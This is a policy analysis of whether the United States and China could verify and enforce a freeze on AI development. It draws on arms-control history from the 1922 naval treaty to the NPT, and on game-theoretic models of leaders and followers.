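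Both are persuasive about how people use a finished model. A freeze on building new models is a different problem, because inspectors would mostly look for chips and training runs. The table lists what they could find.

| Activity | Signs of it | What a search might give away |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster of 100,000 chips | Buildings, power lines, chip sales | Its size and location |
| A large training run at a known site | Records of the computation | Code, data and the model's design |
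| Research on 1,000 chips | Missing chips, informers | Research methods at every site searched |
| Research on a few chips | Informers, movements of specialists | The same, plus researchers' private lives |

Smaller clusters are much harder to detect by their power use. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a cluster of 100,000 needs about 140 megawatts, as much as a city. A cluster of 1,000, which Barnett's figures suggest would be enough for a typical new training method in 2028, needs 1.4 megawatts. Thousands of ordinary factories and office buildings each use that much.

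Such a project would not need a secret data centre for its final training run either. If a secret team made its methods four times as efficient, which would take about nine months if efficiency improved sixfold a year, the follower in the earlier worked example could train a model to match the leader's frozen one using only its own declared chips. A team with few chips would probably need longer. Inspectors should notice the final run, but the United States would then have only the length of that run to respond.

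Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research would be frightening in itself, much more so than counting chips. Democracies would have particular trouble agreeing to it. An American court might stop officials from tracking scientists and reading their messages, whereas the Chinese government can already watch its own scientists. China could also control what foreign inspectors see.

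AI also has many civilian uses, so countries give up more by limiting it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of governments that want to end an expensive military competition without losing the technology's civilian benefits. The more medical or industrial research a treaty permits, the more legitimate projects a government can use to hide forbidden work.

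### What happens after detection?

Fred Iklé, who later ran the American arms control agency, asked in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" He had already argued in the RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that a country will not fear detection unless it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains. Iklé doubted that the other side would respond once it saw cheating, which Coe and Vaynman's model assumes it will.

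*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out Iklé's reasons why detecting a violation may not lead to effective punishment. The public around the world soon forgets violations, and the injured country may not want to endanger other policies that seem more important. Economic sanctions are hard to sustain and work better on cautious violators than on reckless ones. Iklé also distinguished a military response that restores the old balance from one that leaves the violator worse off. A violator that expects only the first has little to lose, a position he summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

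With AI, even that understates the violator's advantage, because nobody can make it forget what it has learned. Suppose a follower breaks a hold-in-place freeze in secret, and then works openly at full speed once the leader finds out. The leader loses

v × D + H

months of its lead, where v is the speed of the secret project as a share of normal progress, D is the months until detection and H is the months until the leader resumes work. A secret project at one-third speed that lasts a year costs the leader four months. If Washington then argues for three months about what to do, it loses three more, which would use up the whole average American lead of seven months. Each month of hesitation costs three times as much as a month of undetected cheating.

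Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of government in the violating country. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* observed in 1985 that political will can disappear almost overnight, even though detection technology only improves.

A democracy needs evidence it can show to voters and allies, and getting it takes time. Iklé wrote that such evidence must "impress the public as authoritative and impartial". Roberts recounts that many American allies did not believe the Reagan administration's claims about Soviet chemical weapons in Asia. Evidence of a secret AI project might well come from one informer or an intercepted message, and the United States could lose that source by publishing the evidence.

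Iklé's pessimism may not carry over fully to AI. He thought a democracy would have to accept higher military spending to respond to cheating, but here it could let its companies go back to work, which they would be eager to do. However, if the freeze existed because more capable AI might kill everyone, resuming work would endanger the democracy too, so China might doubt the threat. An authoritarian leader would have the same problem making such a threat credible.

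### Do democracies restrain themselves too much?

Washington tends to keep to the "spirit" of an agreement long after its opponents have stopped, according to a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). Senator Malcolm Wallop, who advised the American side in the strategic arms talks of the 1970s, believed that Western democracies come to value the negotiating process more than its results. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* adds that the Soviets accepted the spirit of an agreement as binding only when it suited them.

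All three oppose the arms control they describe. In Roberts's account, one extreme of the Cold War debate held that dictatorships always cheat and democracies always comply too much, while the other ignored evidence of cheating because the accusers disliked treaties.

A democracy may spend less after signing a treaty simply because it was already spending less. Wohlstetter (1974) showed that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen almost exponentially since its peak of 1956–61. That decline began about a decade before the first strategic arms agreements in 1972.

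American AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to use everything a freeze allowed, unlike an army whose budget Congress has cut. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, they would train models up to it. They would be more likely to do less than the freeze allowed if it banned research in vague terms. Company lawyers might forbid any work that could break the ban, and researchers might leave for other fields, whereas Chinese officials could order a team to stay together. Nobody has tested how large this effect would be.

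### Advantages of a democratic signatory

The rule of law, which Dodge and Hochberg see as a handicap, also makes an American promise easier to believe. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that leaders suffer politically at home when they make a public threat and back down. He suggested that democratic leaders suffer more, so their threats are more credible. By extension, a president who had won the Senate's approval for a freeze would suffer politically for secretly breaking it, and equally for ignoring Chinese cheating after promising to punish it.

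Fearon was writing about crises, not treaties. Jessica Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, found that many authoritarian leaders also answer to people who can remove them, such as senior party officials, and that their threats are about as credible as those of democratic leaders. Xi Jinping has weakened those checks in China, so its government's promises may now be less credible than they once were.

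An authoritarian government that wants to comply can stop its own companies quickly. When China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, its recorded share of world Bitcoin mining fell to almost nothing within weeks. By September it was back to about a fifth, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, because miners had gone underground. Chinese authorities can evidently close large sites, but even they miss some small ones. The United States can act quickly too. In June 2026 its Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. In either country, the power to stop companies doesn't prevent cheating that the government itself has ordered.

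China's dependence on foreign chips gives the United States a way to limit a secret project and to punish an open one. Dodge and Hochberg's alternative to a treaty relies on the same dependence. Tracking chips well enough to keep them out of China would also make large secret clusters difficult. Enforcement is imperfect in both cases. They mention a 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking such chips through cloud services. Smuggled chips are especially useful for cheating because inspectors have no record of them.

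American intelligence agencies might detect what inspectors missed, but their record on secret weapons programmes is mixed. Coe and Vaynman describe how the agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, then wrongly concluded in 2002, largely on the basis of presumption, that Iraq was still seeking forbidden weapons. Their model excludes the second kind of error because it assumes the watching country never makes a false accusation. Evidence about secret AI research would often be just as thin, and a false alarm could restart the race when no one had cheated.

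Democracies can also use treaties to gain ground. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments have used arms control to seek advantage as well as stability and disarmament, and that the Nixon administration combined such aims in its 1972 treaty on missile defence.

Finally, elected governments leave agreements. The first Trump administration abandoned the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and George W. Bush had earlier withdrawn from the missile defence treaty. Russia has also abandoned commitments, including New START inspections and data exchanges in 2023. For Beijing, an American election every four years is a serious risk to any freeze. But being able to leave openly also limits how much the United States could lose, because it doesn't have to stay in a bad deal. In a book summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026),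 Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can even make arms control possible.

### What studies of treaty compliance find

The statistical evidence is divided on whether democracies keep their promises better than non-democracies. Brett Ashley Leeds found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) that non-democracies were more likely to violate their alliance commitments when war came. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) that democracies were less likely to fight for their allies. They suggest that changing majorities make it hard for a democracy to stick to a burdensome promise.

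Neither result applies directly to a freeze. Failing to help an ally is public, whereas the main worry with a freeze is secret cheating. There are also too few arms control treaties between great powers for a convincing statistical comparison.

All such studies also face a selection problem, because countries tend to sign treaties that require what they already intend to do. Jana von Stein showed in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that much of the apparent effect of one set of international monetary rules came from differences between the countries that signed and those that didn't. A capability freeze would require a great deal of change, but George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that most treaties require little, and that compliance rates are high partly for that reason.

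The compliance record is also skewed because violations are easier to detect in open countries. Suppose an open and a closed country each break ten promises, and outsiders discover nine of the open country's violations but only three of the closed country's. The open country would seem three times as dishonest. If a study finds that democracies comply slightly better, the true difference, including undetected violations, could therefore be much larger.

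### Democracy or being ahead?

Suppose that China led in AI and the United States followed. American companies would still face independent courts and a free press, and an American president would still need evidence to show the public. China would still find it easier to hide a small research team, which it could then use to extend its lead. These effects depend on how open each country is rather than on which one leads. A democracy might also still restrain itself more than a treaty requires, though the evidence for this is weak.

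Other effects depend on which country is ahead, and would reverse if China led. China would then have the more valuable secrets to lose to inspectors, and the United States would gain from a common ceiling that let it catch up. Under several kinds of government, Russia behaved as one would expect of a country that was behind. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*, it often proposed bans on weapons it did not yet have, while the United States, usually ahead, often proposed freezes. Dodge and Hochberg's second reason for China's interest in a treaty, that China is behind, also depends on which country leads.

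Slow responses to a breach are only partly due to democracy. The need for public evidence mostly affects democracies, but any government would hesitate to restart a technology it considered dangerous. If China became a democracy, it would find it harder to hide a breach, but a shared cap on capabilities would still let it catch up.

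## What did earlier arms freezes do to the signatories' relative positions?

Earlier freezes usually kept the signatories' relative positions steady in whatever the agreement limited, while the signatories went on competing in areas it didn't limit. The country that gained, sometimes the leader and sometimes the follower, was generally the one that made better use of those areas. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and people still disagree about who gained in most of them.

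### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned bigger battleships while their economies were shrinking. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for at least ten years and scrap many of those they had. He argued that the limits had to follow each navy's existing strength, because every nation was equally free to go on competing (speech printed in Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921). That principle makes the resulting treaty the closest precedent for a freeze that holds each party in place.

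Three months later the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the treaty. It set the long-term limits for the first three at a ratio of 5:5:3, and France and Italy were each limited to a third of the American figure (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The figures for the tonnage each power gave up come from *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon.

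| Tons | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships given up | 771,000 | 591,000 | 415,000 |
| Capital ships kept in 1922 | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |
| Long-term limit on capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Limit on aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |

Britain had the largest fleet afloat, but the United States had the largest building programme and had spent more than $330 million on 15 unfinished capital ships. British ministers feared that the Americans would overtake them unless Britain spent overwhelming sums, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. "Existing strength" was therefore ambiguous, and Hughes wanted it to include the work already done on unfinished ships, which favoured the United States.

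Japan's naval planners wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. American codebreakers were reading Japanese telegrams, which helped Hughes judge what Tokyo would accept. In return for accepting the lower ratio, Japan asked for a freeze on bases. The United States and Britain agreed not to build or strengthen bases on most of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines, and Japan accepted the same rule for its outlying islands. In a war with Japan, an American fleet would have had to cross the ocean and fight without a major base nearby.

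Negotiators also had trouble freezing the quality of ships. Japan insisted on keeping its newest battleship, the *Mutsu*, and gave up an old one instead. *Smaller Navies*, a newspaper telegram of December 1921, reports Hughes's view that the swap made little difference to tonnage but a considerable difference to efficiency. To restore the balance, the United States was allowed to finish two battleships that were about 90% complete, and Britain to build two new ones, despite the ban on building.

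#### Competition in cruisers

Hughes had also proposed 5:5:3 limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the final treaty dropped them. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but not the number of cruisers a country could have. Krepon calls the ten-year building holiday a fiction because the competition carried on in cruisers and submarines.

Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage in the 1920s as the American and Japanese navies combined, according to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute. The United States fell behind, and Time magazine reported in about 1924 that it would need 21 more light cruisers to reach the 5:5:3 ratio in that class, while Britain and Japan needed none. Congress authorised eight large cruisers but at first paid for only two.

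In 1930 the powers signed a second treaty, in London, that finally limited cruiser numbers. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers and Japan 12. But the Americans agreed to finish theirs slowly, so Japan's strength in heavy cruisers would reach 72% of the American level in 1935 before declining. A follower can therefore gain on the leader for several years under a fixed ratio if it reaches its limit sooner.

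The 1922 treaty set no limit on aircraft. In his proposal, Hughes said a limit wasn't practicable because governments could easily adapt commercial planes for naval use. The treaty did cap aircraft carriers, but it let countries convert into carriers some of the capital ships they would otherwise have scrapped. Japan converted two, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

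#### Building below the limit, and Japan's exit

Many American naval officers blamed the treaties for leaving the country weak. Henry Stimson, who negotiated the London treaty, replied that Congress and the President, with public support, had stopped the building. The evidence mostly supports him. The United States could have built many more ships without breaking any limit. Congress did not authorise a fleet of full treaty strength until 1934, when it approved 102 new warships over eight years, according to an encyclopedia entry on *The Vinson‐Trammel Act*. This is a case of a democracy building less than a treaty allowed, but a tired public and a tight budget explain it at least as well as the treaty does.

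By then Japan's navy had turned against the ratio. It wanted to replace the freeze on relative strength with a "common upper limit" for the three largest navies. Carl Vinson, chairman of the U.S. House naval committee, refused. He threatened to have five American ships built for every three that Japan laid down, the Evening Star's *Naval Parity* (1934) reported. EBSCO's account dates Japan's formal renunciation to 29 December 1934. The treaty required two years' notice, so it expired at the end of 1936. Japan then secretly built the *Yamato* class, battleships of about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

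#### Did Japan gain?

Samuel Eliot Morison, the American navy's historian of the Second World War, thought the treaties had left Guam and the Philippines defenceless. The diplomatic historian Arthur Tiedemann, whom Krepon quotes, took a more even-handed view that the treaty protected both countries' home territories but gave Japan "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters". On this reading, the limit on bases was worth more to Japan than the missing 10% of tonnage.

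The rival reading is that Japan could not have won the race that the treaty stopped. Its naval budget had grown more than fivefold between 1915 and 1921 and took almost a third of national spending. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had championed the buildup, admitted that Japan could not continue at that pace. If both countries had finished the ships they had started or were about to start, and scrapped the same old ones, Japan would have had about half the American tonnage instead of 60%, based on the figures in Hughes's proposal. This estimate excludes eight Japanese ships that existed only as plans.

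Both readings imply that Japan did better with the treaty than it would have if the United States had been determined to outbuild it, but they differ on whether the United States would have been. Hughes believed that Congress would refuse to pay for large bases in the Philippines and Guam anyway, and it might well have refused to pay for all 15 ships. If so, the United States would not have built the lead it gave up.

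According to Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, the Washington Treaty was meant to give each country enough force to defend itself while making victory too uncertain to risk war. It partly achieved this for about a decade. The treaty froze ships but put almost no limits on the capacity to build them. The United States still had a larger economy than Japan when the treaty ended, and it outbuilt Japan many times over during the war.

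### The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958–1961

In autumn 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They signed no treaty and admitted no inspectors, and they could still design and manufacture weapons and build missiles. All three hurried to test before the pause. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, more than double its total for the previous year. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, after the United States and Britain had stopped.

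The United States was ahead overall, but less clearly in the largest weapons. Figures in President Kennedy's address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962) imply that the United States conducted 20 tests of about a megaton or more before the moratorium, and the Soviet Union 16.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, after many months of secret preparation, and carried out more than 40 tests in two months. Fourteen were in the megaton range, which raised its total of such tests to 30, against 20 for the United States. More than half of the series was for developing new weapons. Kennedy authorised underground tests within days, but the United States had no atmospheric series ready. He planned to begin one in late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed. For comparison, the average American lead in AI is about seven months.

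Kennedy said his government had thoroughly examined the idea of keeping a test series in reserve and found it impossible. In a "society of free choice", he argued, leading scientists would not spend years preparing for an experiment that might never happen, and large laboratories could not remain fully alert while waiting for someone else to break an agreement. He concluded that the United States should never again offer an uninspected moratorium.

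Kennedy conceded that the Soviet test series had not by itself produced nuclear superiority. He feared that the data would help Soviet laboratories for two or three years, and that another series might follow while the West stood still. The United States instead carried out 96 tests in 1962, more than the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union, as the follower, had gained months and a large amount of data, but the United States, as the leader, recovered because it had the money and the scientists to respond.

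Whether the Soviet Union broke a promise is also open to dispute. President Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, although it would give notice before testing again. France, an American ally, began testing in February 1960. Kennedy was justifying his own tests, so he had a strong reason to present the Soviet decision as treachery. The secret Soviet preparation matters more to the balance of power than the legal position, because the United States would have been just as unprepared if the moratorium had lapsed properly.

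Later events also cast doubt on Kennedy's claim that readiness was impossible. His *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) records that in January 1963 he delayed some tests during negotiations while keeping the ability to resume at any time. That August the three countries agreed to ban all but underground tests. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* points out that this was only nine months after the Cuban missile crisis.

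Exempting underground tests from the ban removed the need for on-site inspections. In his *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection* (1962), Kennedy had insisted on visits to suspicious sites because seismic instruments could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union refused to accept enough visits. The exemption also kept American weapons laboratories busy, and a freeze is easier to reverse when it leaves specialists some useful work. The government also funded preparations for a return to atmospheric testing.

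### The SALT I missile freeze of 1972

The Interim Agreement, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. A launcher is a silo on land or a tube in a submarine. Including launchers under construction, the Soviet Union had about 2,358 and the United States had 1,710. Each side kept roughly what it had, so the numbers were unequal. The agreement also allowed each country to replace old launchers with new submarine tubes.

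The Soviet Union had 38% more launchers, but the United States had better submarines and more long-range bombers, which the agreement left out. Above all, the United States had started to deploy multiple warheads that could each hit a different target (MIRVs). The Soviet Union had not yet tested any, and the agreement did not limit warheads.

The Americans could therefore expand their forces without adding missile silos or submarine tubes. By the later 1970s they had put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles, for a total of roughly 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers.

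The United States had kept MIRVs out of the freeze, but its advantage did not last. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973, and its larger missiles could eventually carry more warheads each. The largest, the SS-18, could carry ten. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the agreement, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world in which both sides had MIRVs. By the end of the decade, American strategists feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles.

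#### The argument about equal numbers

Senator Henry Jackson objected that the agreement left the United States with fewer launchers. When Congress approved it in September 1972, he attached an amendment asking the President to seek a later treaty that would not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Two years later, in Vladivostok, Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. American politicians had found unequal limits hard to defend even though their country was far ahead in warheads.

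The Nixon administration argued that the freeze barely constrained the United States, which had stopped adding silos in 1967 and could not have finished a new class of missile submarine within five years. The Soviet Union had been adding launchers quickly, so a halt mainly affected the Soviet side. This argument is persuasive for the period of the agreement, but less so against Jackson's worry that a temporary inequality would become the starting point for a permanent treaty.

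#### The freeze campaign of the 1980s

In 1980 the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carried them. Her proposal would have stopped both sides from adding more MIRVs (multiple warheads on a single missile), which the 1972 SALT I freeze on missile launchers had allowed. The campaign drew large crowds, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate did not pass one.

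Supporters of a nuclear freeze thought the two sides were roughly level, so neither would lose by stopping. President Reagan replied that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would make its advantage permanent. Both could cite real figures, since the Soviet Union had more and larger land-based missiles, while the United States had more warheads on submarines and a stronger bomber force. How much these differences mattered depended on what kind of war one imagined.

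Timing also affected which side a freeze would favor. By 1982 the Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of SS-20 missiles that could reach Western Europe, while NATO's answering missiles would not arrive until late 1983, so a freeze that year would have kept the Soviet missiles and stopped the Western ones. Jackson and Senator John Warner proposed that both sides first reduce to equal, much lower levels and then freeze. NATO deployed its missiles, and in 1987 the superpowers agreed to eliminate that whole class of weapon. Reagan's supporters credit the deployment for the agreement. Others give more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to cut military spending, so the episode doesn't settle whether an earlier freeze would have been a mistake.

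### The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention went further than a freeze. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and to destroy any they had. They could keep germs and toxins for medical, protective and other peaceful purposes. The convention had no inspectors, and a country that suspected another of cheating could complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

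The United States had a large and advanced biological weapons programme until Nixon ended it in November 1969. His advisers considered such weapons unnecessary for a country with nuclear ones, and they did not want to encourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. American stocks were mostly gone before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme. From about 1973 it hid much of this work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes an enterprise that employed tens of thousands of people.

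In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found this believable. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. By then the violation had continued for some 16 years without decisive proof.

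The Soviet Union went from rough equality, or somewhat behind, to a very large lead in the weapons that the convention banned, but it is hard to find anything it gained from that lead. Nuclear weapons still deterred an attack on either country, and nobody has shown that the secret arsenal changed the outcome of any Cold War dispute. Nixon's advisers had been right that the United States could do without such weapons. A country can fall behind a rival that cheats on a freeze without serious harm if the banned technology isn't decisive.

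The mistrust was also mutual. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only when he visited American sites in 1991. Better inspection might therefore have both exposed the Soviet programme and removed one of its justifications.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968

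The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) froze the number of countries with nuclear weapons. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, whose first test was in October 1964. Every other country that joined promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted international inspection of its nuclear materials.

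Under the NPT, the five recognized nuclear states accepted no limit on their own arsenals. The Soviet stockpile grew from around 10,000 warheads in the late 1960s to around 40,000 in 1986. Unlike the other agreements here, the NPT stopped the followers and let the leaders continue, and it has preserved the leaders' position longer than any of them.

India refused to sign. It argued that the treaty placed the duties on countries without the bomb and left those with it, including China, free to build more. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962, and the cut-off date was particularly galling because China had qualified by little more than two years. Indian officials later called the treaty's unequal terms "nuclear apartheid". India carried out its first nuclear explosion in 1974, which it described as peaceful, and tested weapons openly in 1998.

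In return for giving up the option of building nuclear weapons, countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty had their right to peaceful nuclear technology recognised, and the members committed to share it. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The main dispute at review conferences has been how far they have kept that promise, although the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000.

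Sharing technology also had drawbacks for the leaders. Dodge and Hochberg note that the earlier Atoms for Peace programme, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, sometimes gave materials and training to countries that then built weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is usually thought to have benefited the nuclear powers, because other countries agreed to respect their monopoly. Another reading is that many of those other countries gained more. A country such as Sweden or Egypt had less to fear from its neighbours' nuclear ambitions once those neighbours had also promised not to build a bomb. In 1963 Kennedy thought that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason. Most countries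 never tried to build a bomb, American pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan from continuing, and American military protection made the bomb less necessary for many allies.

### What carries over to AI

Tonnage and launchers were imperfect measures, but both sides could count them, and inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way. Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to treat AI this way, because AI is a general-purpose technology. But the naval treaty also covered civilian ships, forbidding most peacetime preparations to arm merchant ships.

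Chips are a much worse guide to AI capability than tonnage was to naval strength. The 1922 treaty assumed that a capital ship would last 20 years, and it restricted improvements to existing ones. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines, but with few exceptions it could not fit bigger guns. No similar assumption would hold for chips, because AI methods improve so fast. Better methods would increase what developers could do with a limited number of chips, much as multiple warheads increased what each side could do with the launchers SALT I allowed.

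SALT I also shows the risk of exempting a technology from an agreement because one side leads in it. The treaty didn't restrict MIRVs, in which the United States led, and the Soviet Union later exploited the exemption. The United States could similarly exempt AI research from a freeze because American laboratories are better at it. But Chinese companies already copy American methods, so they could probably exploit the exemption sooner than the Soviet Union did.

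Warships also took a long time to build, so a rival that noticed new construction had time to respond. The treaty let a navy start a replacement three years before the old ship retired, and a country had to give two years' notice before leaving. Large AI data centres also give rivals some time to respond, but secret research gives them almost none. It could give as little warning as the Soviet preparations for the 1961 tests.

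The United States might restart AI development after a freeze faster than the nuclear test moratorium suggests. US atmospheric testing teams had nothing else to do during the moratorium, whereas under most kinds of freeze AI companies would still have customers to serve, existing models to run and safety research to do, which would keep their engineers and data centres in use. A broad ban on research would come closer to the problem Kennedy faced, because the people who knew how to improve the best models might move to other work.

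Biological weapons are the nearest precedent for secret AI research. In both cases a small laboratory can hide behind legitimate civilian work, and the evidence may come from a defector many years later. The Soviet deception did little strategic harm because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence would also survive a secret AI breakthrough, but it might not help much against cyberattacks, economic dominance or an AI system that nobody could control. Tolerating the same amount of cheating is therefore riskier with AI.

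On the American side, the largest difference from earlier freezes is the role of private companies. Shipyards and missile manufacturers were often private, but governments were almost their only customers for these weapons and could stop a programme by cancelling an order. AI companies sell to millions of people and businesses, and investors pay for their data centres. A freeze would therefore threaten far more private money than any of these agreements did, and the companies could spend some of that money on resisting it. Even with less at stake, three American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against an agreement at the 1927 Geneva naval conference. Shearer claimed credit for the conference's failure and sued the shipbuilders for more money, but it failed mostly because the British and American governments disagreed about cruisers.

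## Would the leader and the follower both accept a freeze?

The United States and China would probably not both accept a freeze on the terms either would offer today. The better a freeze protects the American lead, the less reason China has to sign it. Neither government asked for one in 2026. They might still agree if both came to fear uncontrolled AI more than the other's victory, or if the United States compensated China for staying behind.

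### Why both sides care about relative position

A freeze could make both countries safer and still fail because one of them gains less. The political scientist Joseph Grieco described this problem in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). Governments worry that a partner who gains more from an agreement today will use the difference against them later. Grieco wrote the value of an agreement to a country as

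U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the country's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much it minds the gap. k is larger between rivals than between allies. Suppose a hold-in-place freeze is worth 10 to the United States, which becomes safer and keeps its lead, and 6 to China. If k is 1, the deal is worth 2 to China, which signs. If k is 2, the deal is worth −2 and China refuses, although the freeze would have made it safer.

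Robert Powell explained in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) why governments only sometimes care whether another country gains more than they do. In his model, a country that gains more can later turn its advantage into military force. Neither side will risk letting the other gain more if a war could be won with few losses, but they can accept unequal gains if war would be ruinous for both.

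Nuclear weapons make war between the United States and China ruinous, so by Powell's reasoning there should be room for an unequal deal. But AI might change that. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the fear that powerful AI would give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way on everything and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that this is technically possible, but think foreign governments may still fear it. For China, this fear makes being held in second place more alarming, but it also makes a freeze more valuable as a way to stop the United States.

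Whether each country accepts a freeze also depends on what it expects to happen without one. A hold-in-place freeze preserves today's gap, which a follower that expects to catch up within two years would see as a loss, as would a leader that expects its lead to grow. Both could refuse the same freeze because each expects to do better in the race. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. The Global Times has cited Stanford's misleading 2.7% gap as evidence of China's progress. A hold-in-place freeze will look worse to China the more it overestimates its progress.

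### When does waiting beat rushing?

Carlsmith thinks the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma can make the situation seem harder than it is. In such a dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. He imagines a country that puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%, and if humanity survives, the resulting world is somewhere between one the country leads and one its rival leads.

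If the rival is going to rush, the country should rush too, because winning means a lower risk and a better world. But if the rival is going to wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and the country may prefer to wait even without a treaty. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each will chase a hare instead if he expects the others to leave. There are two stable outcomes, one where both wait and one where both rush.

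Carlsmith doesn't put values on these outcomes, but some simple arithmetic shows when his example really is a stag hunt. Let a world that the country leads be worth 1, a rival-led world v, and extinction 0. Let p be the chance that the country still leads after the freeze. If both sides wait, the surviving world is worth on average

m = p + (1 − p)v

Waiting is worth 0.9 × m, because humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. Rushing alone is worth 0.5, so waiting is better when m is above 5/9, or about 0.56. This requires p to be above 0.56 for a country that sees no value in a rival-led world (v = 0), but only above 0.11 for a country that considers a rival-led world half as good as its own (v = 0.5).

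The next table gives the value of each outcome to the country when p is 0.5 and each side has an even chance of finishing first if both rush.

| Outcome | If v = 0.5 | If v = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| The country rushes, the rival waits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| The country waits, the rival rushes | 0.20 | 0 |

With v at 0.5, the country does best by copying its rival, as in a stag hunt. If v falls to 0, it does better by rushing whatever its rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Both columns use the same risks of extinction and differ only in v, which reflects the country's opinion of its rival.

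The results depend heavily on the risks Carlsmith chose for illustration. The table below shows, under other assumptions, how sure a country would have to be of keeping its lead.

| Risk if it rushes alone | Risk if both wait | p needed if v = 0 | p needed if v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.89 |

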